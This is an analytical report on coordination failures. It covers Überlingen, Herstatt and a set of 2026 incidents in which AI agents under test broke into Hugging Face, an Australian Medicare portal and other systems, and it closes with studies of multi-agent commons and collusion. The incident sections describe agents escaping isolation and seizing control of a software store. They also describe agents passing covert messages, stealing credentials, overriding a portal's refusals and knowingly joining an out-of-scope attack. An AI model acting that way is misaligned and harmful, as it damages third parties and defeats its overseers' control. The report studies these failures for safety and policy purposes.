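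Firms that deal with each other for years might manage without an enforcer. Suppose each of two firms reports its incidents until the other hides one, and then never reports again. A firm that hides an incident gets 3 instead of 1 in that round but gives up 1 in every later round. Reporting is then the better choice if the firm values each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before. But this works only if the firms can tell when an incident has been hidden, which is hard to distinguish from there being no incident. Among many firms that rarely meet, an enforced duty to report is much more dependable.

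In the second game, the warning channel works only if both firms use it. Perhaps each report contains half the evidence needed to identify an attacker. If both report, each gains 3. A firm that reports alone loses 2, and a silent firm gets 0:

| | Firm B reports | Firm B stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A reports | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| Firm A stays silent | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

A does best to report if B reports and to stay silent if B stays silent. Both outcomes are therefore stable. Two firms that have never reported can remain silent indefinitely even though each would prefer that both report, which economists call a coordination failure.

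Each firm's decision here depends on how likely it thinks the other is to report. If A thinks B will report with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from reporting, which is positive when *p* is above 0.4. A common standard with an agreed format and starting date may be enough to give A that confidence. Once both firms report, neither has any reason to stop, so no one needs to impose fines.

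Coordination gets harder as more firms are needed. If the channel needed eleven firms and each decided independently, joining would be worthwhile for a firm only if each of the other ten was at least about 91% likely to take part. A legal duty could then help start the channel, even if the authorities rarely had to enforce it.

Real reporting can resemble either game. If a report exposes a firm to lawsuits and mostly helps its competitors, a voluntary standard will probably attract few reports. If the main obstacle is that nobody wants to build a connection that others won't use, a standard could be enough.

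### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS, an automatic system that detects other planes nearby. When two planes with TCAS are about to collide, their units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

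Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, found no evidence of a fault in either unit (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). Both planes were at about 36,000 feet when an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended.

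The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions because the system did not send them to the ground. The Boeing's crew reported its descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but by then he was dealing with another aircraft at a different workstation and did not hear the message.

If both crews had followed TCAS, the planes would have passed each other safely, according to simulations by the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol. They would probably also have missed each other if both crews had followed the controller, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet lower by the time their paths crossed. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. In game theory this is miscoordination, and under the broader definition it is a case of incompatible orders.

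The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for aviation, had not clearly settled which instruction took priority. BFU found ICAO's rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, and the same defects reached national rules and airlines' manuals. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, attributes the collision to two crews each following their own airline's procedures. That explanation is a little too simple, because the Tupolev's manual contradicted itself. It gave controllers the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but another passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction.

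There was also plain negligence. The Zurich controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had shut off a visual collision warning and the main telephone lines. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss company responsible, accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly. Zurich could have kept the planes the required distance apart on its own, and BFU concluded that doing so would certainly have prevented the accident.

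The accident as a whole therefore doesn't fit the definition, but its last stage does. Once Zurich air traffic control had let the planes get too close, their safety depended on both crews following the same rule. The Boeing's crew did what the BFU considered correct but still died. The Tupolev's airline could have given TCAS priority in its own manual, which would probably have been enough that night. But no airline could make the rule reliable alone, because it works only if other airlines' crews follow it too.

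A controller at the German control centre in Karlsruhe received a collision warning about two minutes before the impact and tried to phone Zurich. At first he could not get through, and once the lines were back, nobody answered. According to the FAA account, the rules required him to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside his own area. He could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but BFU thought this would have confused everyone and very probably not prevented the collision, so a working phone line would have been more useful to Karlsruhe than more authority.

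Aviation institutions had a warning before the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen but didn't act on it in time. After two Japanese airliners nearly collided in 2001, Japan asked for a rule that pilots follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, whatever a controller tells them. Its report came out eleven days after the Überlingen collision. BFU, Germany's accident investigator, recommended the same rule in October 2002. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, adopted it in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

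Better automation might also have prevented the collision. Engineers had already developed a modification to TCAS that, in Eurocontrol's analysis, would have reversed the original instructions. The planes would then have stayed far enough apart if the Boeing's crew had followed the new instructions. A technical improvement can sometimes make up for a disagreement that institutions have left unresolved.

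### The closure of Herstatt Bank

In currency trading, neither side could safely pay first. *Settlement risk in foreign exchange markets and CLS Bank* (Galati, 2002) describes how German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank with a large currency business, at 15:30 on 26 June 1974. Some of its trading partners had already paid it German marks that day and were waiting for dollars in return. American markets had only just opened, and Herstatt's bank in New York stopped all dollar payments from its account. The trades due for settlement were worth an estimated $200 million.

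Other banks in New York then refused to send money until they had confirmation that they had received what they were owed. Although this was sensible for each bank, it was very harmful to the banks as a group. Over the next three days, the amount passing through New York's main settlement system for such payments fell by about 60%. The trouble also reached London. Bank Underground's *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt Bank* (2015) recounts that in July the governor of the Bank of England agreed to let British banks know, "delicately", that the Bank would consider helping those with difficulties in the currency markets.

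Herstatt's collapse was one bank's failure, but the way it spread fits the definition of a coordination failure well. The two halves of a currency trade went through separate national payment systems with different opening hours. A bank could protect itself by insisting on receiving its money first, but if every bank did this, no trade would go through. Banks also needed information held on the other side of the trade. In a 1995 survey, central banks found that a bank could wait more than three days after committing its own payment to confirm that the other currency had arrived.

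Banks reduced the danger by measuring their exposures better and by netting, which means offsetting what they owe each other and paying only the difference. Netting between pairs of banks cut the payments it covered by about 50%, and netting through a central clearing house cut them by about 70%. Payment systems also stayed open longer so that their hours overlapped more. But some danger remained because, as Galati points out, none of this made the two halves of a trade final at the same moment.

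That took shared infrastructure. A group of large banks set up CLS Bank, which opened in September 2002. It uses payment-versus-payment, under which neither half of a trade goes through unless the other does. The banks had an obvious interest in such a system, yet it opened 28 years after Herstatt, and not entirely on their initiative. Central banks had adopted a strategy in 1996 to press the industry for a solution, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2007) calls CLS a direct consequence of that strategy.

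CLS nearly eliminates the risk that a member loses the full amount of a trade when its trading partner fails, but only for trades that go through it. It started with seven currencies and had 18 by 2023. Advisor Perspectives (2023) estimated that nearly a third of the $7 trillion in daily currency trading was still exposed to a Herstatt-style loss, much of it in emerging-market currencies. Institutions outside a shared arrangement can remain exposed for decades after its members have solved the problem.

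### Two questions for any incident

Two questions help to separate a coordination failure from a fault in an AI model:

- Would the incident have happened if the model had behaved perfectly?
- Would it have happened, or done as much harm, if the institutions had acted together?

A perfect model, in this sense, follows its principal's legitimate instructions, respects other people's limits and asks when it has reason to doubt. Because it isn't all-knowing, it may still attack a real network if its operators sincerely tell it that the network is a simulation and nothing suggests otherwise.

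The answers can combine in four ways:

| Would it still have happened with a perfect model? | Would it still have done as much harm if the institutions had acted together? | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Yes | A fault in the model |
| Yes | No | A coordination failure |
| No | No | Both |
| Yes | Yes | One organisation's negligence, misuse or an accident |

The payment to the fraudster belongs in the second row. A misaligned agent that attacks twenty suppliers one after another belongs in the third row if the first supplier could have warned the rest. A warning would have prevented most of the attacks, although a better model would have prevented them all.

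The questions don't determine who is to blame. If we substitute TCAS for the model, the Überlingen collision also falls in the second row, even though Zurich air traffic control was plainly negligent.

The answer to the second question also depends on how much time the institutions had. On the afternoon of 26 June 1974, the German authorities could perhaps have waited to close Herstatt until New York's banks had closed, so that its dollar payments went out first. Banks and central banks could not have built CLS that day, but they could have started on it years earlier.

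## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered other organisations' systems

During 2026, AI agents entered the systems of a software company, a government agency and several other organisations without their permission. Most of these agents were running in tests that AI developers or outside testers had set up, rather than working for customers, which is why so much of the evidence comes from the developers.

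### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, agents in an OpenAI test broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents exercises from ExploitGym, a set of security tasks in which a model must find a flaw in a program and exploit it. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

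Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left each other messages in a shared software store inside OpenAI's research network and also used it to reach the internet.

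Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their exercises. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because many had already concluded that their own task was impossible. Neither explanation involves hostility towards Hugging Face, but the agents took production credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories from it.

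OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8–26 May | In training runs, OpenAI's agents begin leaving messages in the software store and then reach the internet through it. Around 26 May an internal team sees some of this. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call responders advise that the run need not stop. |
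| 5 July | After the store crashes, staff discover that agents had taken administrator control of it. They take it offline. |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI reports a flaw to the store's maker, JFrog, and resumes its security tests the next day. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, by a different route. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out. |
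| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI concerns activity in its own network. |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly. |

The attack happened during evaluations, although some accounts place it in training. The technical reports from OpenAI and from Wijk and colleagues both trace it to the ExploitGym runs of early July. The confusion is understandable because the agents developed the habits behind the attack in training. OpenAI found that some training runs had rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, and that agents increasingly shared data through improvised channels over one of those runs. The research model that did most of the damage had trained while the first message board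 was in use. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police. It publicly disclosed the attack five days after it began. OpenAI identified the source nine days after the attack began and seven days after it ended.

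That identification required evidence from both companies. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company, and it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in to its own systems, and it had found the network address of OpenAI's software store while investigating. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail. The companies had been in contact since 17 July, so they spent three days in contact without either realising that the other had related evidence.

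Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the logs. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This seems to have caused little delay, because the analysis still took hours rather than days, but a victim without the hardware or staff to run its own model could have been unable to complete the analysis. One remedy would be for AI companies to agree on a way to verify victims of an attack and give them access quickly.

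The delays inside OpenAI did more harm. The internal team's observation in late May came about 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and the alerts on 27 June and 5 July came 14 and six days before it. The staff who responded in June recognised that agents were using the store as a message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand this in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Because OpenAI held all this information and had the authority to stop the tests, this was a failure of internal safeguards rather than of coordination among institutions.

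The attack would not have happened if the model had behaved perfectly. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway, partly to help other agents. Working isolation would also have prevented it, whatever the agents tried. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that it uses in its products cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both figures are the company's own, calculated with hindsight, but it's hard to doubt that these safeguards would have helped.

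Joint action by the institutions would probably have made much less difference. In May, agents in training had already used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. If OpenAI had told Hugging Face then, Hugging Face could have looked for other exposed credentials and revoked them. But to give that warning, OpenAI would have had to understand what its agents were doing, and it could then have stopped them itself. The attack therefore resulted from a fault in the model that OpenAI's safeguards failed to contain. Poor coordination mostly made it take longer to identify the source.

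OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and, by 23 July, had reportedly shut down all work with the family of research models involved. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It found and shut down one remaining version on 29 July, nine days after it had identified its agents as the likely attackers. It paused internal work with GPT-6 Astra in August and paused training in the autumn.

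### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the government agency that runs the national health insurance scheme, Medicare, has a statistics portal where researchers look up aggregate figures. In June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine visited the portal for the same purpose. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent broke in.

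The agent read non-public aggregate statistics, along with internal file names and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI confirmed that this was also an evaluation, in a statement included in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, although some reports say the model was in training.

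On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened, in Australian Eastern Standard Time:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs. |
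| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public. |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Security staff find the email in their daily check of the inbox. |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw. They tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, at 5.26 pm and take the portal offline at 6 pm. |
| 17 September | The agency briefs advisers to its minister, Katy Gallagher. |
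| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach. |

OpenAI's email arrived on 10 September, Australian time, 83 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. Counting to the email from 18 June, the US date of the access, gives 84 days but mixes two time zones.

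The flawed portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice what its agent had done, and at least another 29 to tell Services Australia. The agency then took just over five and a half days to read the email, confirm the flaw and switch off the portal.

OpenAI said it took 29 days because it was validating and investigating the facts. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave another reason at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. OpenAI also had more senior contacts in the government. Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government formally learned of the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia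 to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

News of the incident also spread slowly within the Australian government. Services Australia rated the incident as low in impact and focused on closing the flaw. When someone in Gallagher's office asked on 19 September whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute, its security chief, Garrett McDonald, said no. He had also planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would not publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Each of these choices made some sense for an agency handling its own incident, but they meant that the AI Safety Institute, which was set up to deal with dangerous AI behaviour, heard nothing for nine days after OpenAI's email.

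At the October hearing of the joint select committee on AI, Kwon apologised and said OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The committee also heard that the problem was larger than it first seemed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents.

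According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI was still searching for more cases, in a review that went back to November 2025. The company was using about 7,000 specialised processors to search roughly 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites.

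Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident, and monitors models in training in real time. It had told the government of New South Wales about a more recent hack within 48 hours, compared with 83 days in the Medicare case. Both changes probably contributed to the faster notification. For most of those 83 days, OpenAI was unaware of the incident, so a policy of prompt notification alone could not have helped during that time.

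The break-in was a fault in the model, because a perfect model would have accepted the portal's refusal. Albanese said there had been clear blocks and that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The task required some internet access, but OpenAI could have limited what the agent did online or watched it in real time. Services Australia also played a part, as the portal was an old system. Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", and Gallagher has since asked for the data to move to a better-protected government platform.

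No arrangement among institutions could realistically have stopped an agent that got in within about an hour, but the delay in fixing the flaw afterwards was a coordination failure. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, yet the portal remained exposed for at least 34 days after that because OpenAI couldn't repair the flaw itself and nothing made it promptly tell those who could. The delay seems to have caused no further damage, but someone with worse intentions could have found the same flaw in that time.

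### The RubyGems registry

RubyGems is a public registry of code packages for the Ruby programming language. In May someone used newly created accounts to flood it with junk packages, some of them malicious. The registry suspended new sign-ups, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker was unknown. An early count put the number of packages removed at more than 120, and RubyGems announced on 13 May that it had stopped the attack (Cybersecurity Help, *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*). The total later passed 500, according to OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*. The attackers did not compromise any existing packages, and the registry planned tighter limits on how fast accounts could publish.

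Outside researchers have attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents on thin evidence. The security firm Socket found more than 150 RubyGems packages containing pages copied from the websites of British local councils. In The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026), Socket describes the packages as repetitive and noisy, and says they do not seem designed to infect large numbers of programmers. Storing public web pages in a code registry is an odd thing for a criminal to do, but it resembles what OpenAI's agents were doing that month with the software store in the company's own network.

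The attribution is plausible but unproven. A person with a badly written script could have left the same traces, and it isn't certain that the council pages and the flood of junk accounts were the same campaign. The earliest confirmed file that OpenAI's agents wrote to an outside platform dates from 26 May, according to the company's technical report, almost two weeks after RubyGems had stopped the attack. That is only weak evidence against the attribution, since the report focuses on events connected with Hugging Face.

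The source of the attack is unknown, so it's impossible to say whether a model was involved or whether a better-behaved one would have prevented it. RubyGems ended the flood on its own, and stricter limits on new accounts might have kept it small. But RubyGems could not identify the attacker from its own records. If the packages did come from a developer's test, that developer had the logs that could prove it, and RubyGems had no obvious way to know which company to ask.

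### Breaches in other developers' tests

Anthropic's models also entered real organisations' systems during tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), from Anadolu Agency, reports that on 30 July the company disclosed three such breaches, which occurred in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The public therefore learned of the earliest breach at least 91 days after it happened. One of the models, Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

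Anthropic later examined a fourth incident. In all four, Claude's operators had wrongly told it that it had no internet access, so better behaviour alone might not have prevented every breach, though proper isolation would have. To the extent that the models missed or ignored signs that the systems were real, they share the fault with whoever set up the tests.

The evidence is much weaker for a similar case involving Google's Gemini. A short Ukrainian news item, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, but the Anthropic evaluations had begun a month earlier. The item doesn't say who noticed the breach or when Google told the companies, so it can't be used to calculate delays or to divide the fault between the model and the test.

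Several developers may use the same outside contractor, such as Irregular, to test their models. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described incidents involving AISI and Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. This connects Irregular with at least one incident but doesn't establish that it ran the Anthropic or Gemini tests.

Suppose a contractor builds a simulated network, accidentally leaves it connected to the internet, and uses it to test models from three developers. All three models attack real companies, and each developer announces a breach. One faulty network made all three breaches possible, and one repair would have prevented them, although the separate announcements make it look as though three sets of safeguards failed independently. Anyone estimating how often test networks fail should count this as one case.

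A shared mistake can give every model the same opportunity to go out of bounds, but it doesn't explain why only some do. In AISI's July exercises, seven models worked in the same simulated environments, and only Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds. Each developer still has to address its own model's behaviour, and each should have checked how the contractor isolated its tests.

The three breaches would be ordinary negligence if the contractor discovered the fault only after all three tests. They would also be a coordination failure if it discovered the fault after the first test but a confidentiality agreement kept it from warning the other two developers, because a warning could have prevented the other two breaches. Sharing a contractor has an advantage here, provided that its contracts let it tell clients about faults. It can repair the fault for every client at once, whereas separate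 testers would each have to hear about it and check their own networks.

### What inquiries had found by December 2026

The Australian government has published little of its own findings, although documents were released in parliament. It commissioned a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November, but did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One recommendation is that the government consider requiring AI incidents to be reported within a fixed time. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

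The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the main outside check on OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. They took no payment from OpenAI and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. However, OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, so they could not confirm its claims.

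There is therefore good independent evidence about what the agents did that week, but not about why OpenAI let the tests continue after the alert on 27 June. The company says it is still examining this. It plans to define in advance which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, who can halt the work, and who coordinates notifying affected organisations.

METR has since called for independent investigations that go further, though it acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes. These questions mostly concern the developer. Investigators would also need records from the organisations that the agents entered if they were to explain why Hugging Face and OpenAI took until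 20 July to connect their investigations, or why an email sat unread in Canberra for a day and a half.

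## Whether well-behaved agents make a safe system together

In most of the 2026 incidents with a known cause, an agent did something that a better-behaved model would have refused to do. Developers could in principle prevent all harm of this kind by training better models, but some harm may also arise among agents that each do what their principals legitimately asked.

### The argument from interaction

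Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that individually aligned agents can still cause collective harm when they share a finite resource, such as a public database or computing power. They make this case in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They want researchers to test a model together with the rules and the other agents around it.

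Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, call this kind of danger emergent systemic risk, meaning a property that arises from interaction between agents, makes the group less safe and does not show up in evaluations of a single model. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

The argument runs in four steps, and each has an objection:

| Claim | Objection |
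| --- | --- |
| Every agent in a group can follow its instructions. | An agent that helps to harm other people is not well behaved, whatever its instructions. |
| Some harms depend on how the agents interact. | The harm still consists of individual actions, and a careful enough agent would avoid its own part. |
| Tests of one agent do not reveal these harms. | A tester can describe the other agents to a single agent and see how it responds. |
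| Governing agents one at a time therefore leaves these harms out. | Training might prevent a harm even if no test of a single agent had revealed it. |

Current practice gives the claim about tests some support. *House Rules*, which introduces a simulated code market for agents, notes that most evaluations isolate a single agent on a cooperative task. But this only describes what evaluators do now, and better tests of single agents might still reveal the problem. That seems to depend on whether the problem is overuse of a shared resource, many agents reacting alike to one signal, or collusion on prices.

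### Overuse of a shared resource

An agent that draws on a shared resource gets the whole benefit of what it takes, while all the users share the loss. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, a simulation of this problem. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than five tons are left, the stock collapses permanently.

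The agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. Suppose each takes 12 instead:

1. In the first month they take 60 tons, and the remaining 40 double to 80.
2. In the second month they take 60 again, and the remaining 20 double to 40.
3. In the third month they want 60 tons but find only 40. Each gets 8 tons, and the lake is empty.

Each agent has caught 32 tons, compared with 120 tons over a year at the sustainable rate. Yet overfishing is tempting because an agent that takes 12 tons for one month while the others take 10 gains two tons at once. The stock then recovers to 96 tons, a small loss that all five agents share. Purchasing agents could overuse a supplier's free quotation service in the same way, each sending a few more queries than it needs until the server fails.

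Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. They ran each problem five times per model and worded the instructions to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, while small models such as Llama-3-8B never kept it going past the first month.

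Conversation helped the agents conserve the resource. When they could not talk to each other, the stronger models overused it by 22%. When a single newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the year fell to 33.3%.

GovSim supports the argument from interaction less than these numbers suggest, because many of the models were bad at the task. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model on its own how much to harvest, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Scores on this single-agent test explained 92% of the variation between models in how long their groups lasted. That is good evidence for the objection that testers can detect such problems one agent at a time. But the 92% figure depends heavily on a few strong models, since most of the other models' groups collapsed almost at once. The testers also had to know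 which shared resource to ask about, which is easy with a simulated lake and harder with agents already at work on the internet.

Groups lasted about four months longer on average when the researchers gave each agent a simple note that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount.

Altruism is a less reliable remedy. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a related simulation in which researchers told some agents to be altruistic and others to be selfish. Where the resource grew quickly, altruistic groups sometimes took so little that they starved, and smaller models often survived longer with selfish instructions.

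### Shared resources with newer models

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a version of the fishing problem with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. He changed the rules, so his results are not directly comparable with the originals. In his version, each agent needs seven units of fish a round and drops out permanently if it runs short and has no savings.

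With plenty of fish, 52.5% of groups got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving. When Rehm let agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the ones that passed, the share rose to 75%. This is encouraging but not firm evidence, because each figure comes from only 40 runs and the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

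In a harder version, the lake shrank over time. It could supply exactly what five agents needed over the whole game if they took care early on. Only 5% of groups managed this, with or without laws, so newer models still usually ruined a shared resource when there was no margin for error.

When the lake could not feed everyone, only 2.5% of the groups with laws avoided starvation. Letting the agents reason at greater length before proposing laws and deciding raised this to 27.5%, but all 11 successful groups did so by voting members out. Separately, giving the agents a common treasury of 100 units, which they could share out by law, also raised the rate to 27.5%, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The reserve made it much easier for the same models to avoid sacrificing anyone.

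### Many agents reacting to one signal

Agents can also cause trouble by making the same sensible decision at the same moment. Suppose 200 bicycle makers each buy 2,000 sets of brakes a quarter, 400,000 in total, and the factories can make 440,000.

1. A news site reports that a large brake factory has closed.
2. Each maker's purchasing agent reads the report and orders 3,000 sets instead of 2,000, to be safe.
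3. The factories receive orders for 600,000 sets and raise their prices.
4. The agents take the higher prices as confirmation of a shortage and order more.

The result would be the same even if the report were false. The factories could easily have handled an extra 1,000 sets from one maker. A tester who gave the report to one agent would see a prudent purchase and probably approve it.

No purchasing agent can see what the other 199 are ordering, so telling the agents to be careful would not help much. The marketplace can see all the orders and could publish the total. Agents built on the same model are also more likely to interpret a report in the same way, so the problem gets worse if most companies buy their agents from the same few developers.

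Trading programs produced something similar in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report on it that September. At 2:32 pm a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

High-frequency traders' programs bought many of these contracts and then began selling them to each other. That increased trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. As prices fell, other firms' systems paused trading, as intended, which left fewer buyers. Some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Futures prices began to recover after the exchange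 automatically halted trading for five seconds.

Each firm's pause was a reasonable precaution, but together the pauses removed the buyers that the market needed. However, the program that sold $4.1 billion was poorly designed because it ignored the price, and a better one might have avoided the crash. American authorities also linked the crash to Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel. The Flash Crash is therefore good evidence that automatic reactions can amplify each other, but weaker evidence that they do so when every participant behaves well.

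### How sellers can collude without agreeing to

Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices high without an agreement, because each has learned that undercutting the others is unprofitable. Suppose two companies sell bicycle grease on the marketplace. Every week, each company's agent decides how many kilograms to offer. The price per kilogram in euros is 100 minus the total number of kilograms offered, and each kilogram costs 10 euros to make.

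If seller B offers 30 kilograms, seller A earns *q*(60 − *q*) from offering *q* kilograms. This is highest when *q* is 30, so 30 is A's best answer to 30, and the same holds for B. Economists call this the Cournot equilibrium, after the French economist who first analysed competition in quantities. If the sellers instead maximised their joint profit, they would offer 45 kilograms between them:

| | Each seller's output | Price | Each seller's profit | Buyers' gain |
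| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competing | 30 | 40 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Colluding | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |

The last column shows the total difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. Collusion earns the two sellers 225 euros more together and costs the buyers 787.5 euros.

Two agents could reach this outcome without communicating. A's agent tries a smaller output for a few weeks. B's agent sees its own profit rise and tries reducing its output too. Whenever either expands again, the other follows and both earn less, so both learn to keep their output low.

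A still has a reason to cheat. If B offers 22.5 kilograms, A can earn about 1,139 euros by offering 33.75. That is roughly 127 euros more than A gets from colluding, but if B responds by competing from then on, A earns 112.5 euros less in every later week than it would by colluding. Continuing to collude is the better choice if A values each week's profit at least 53% as much as the previous week's, and most companies are more patient than that.

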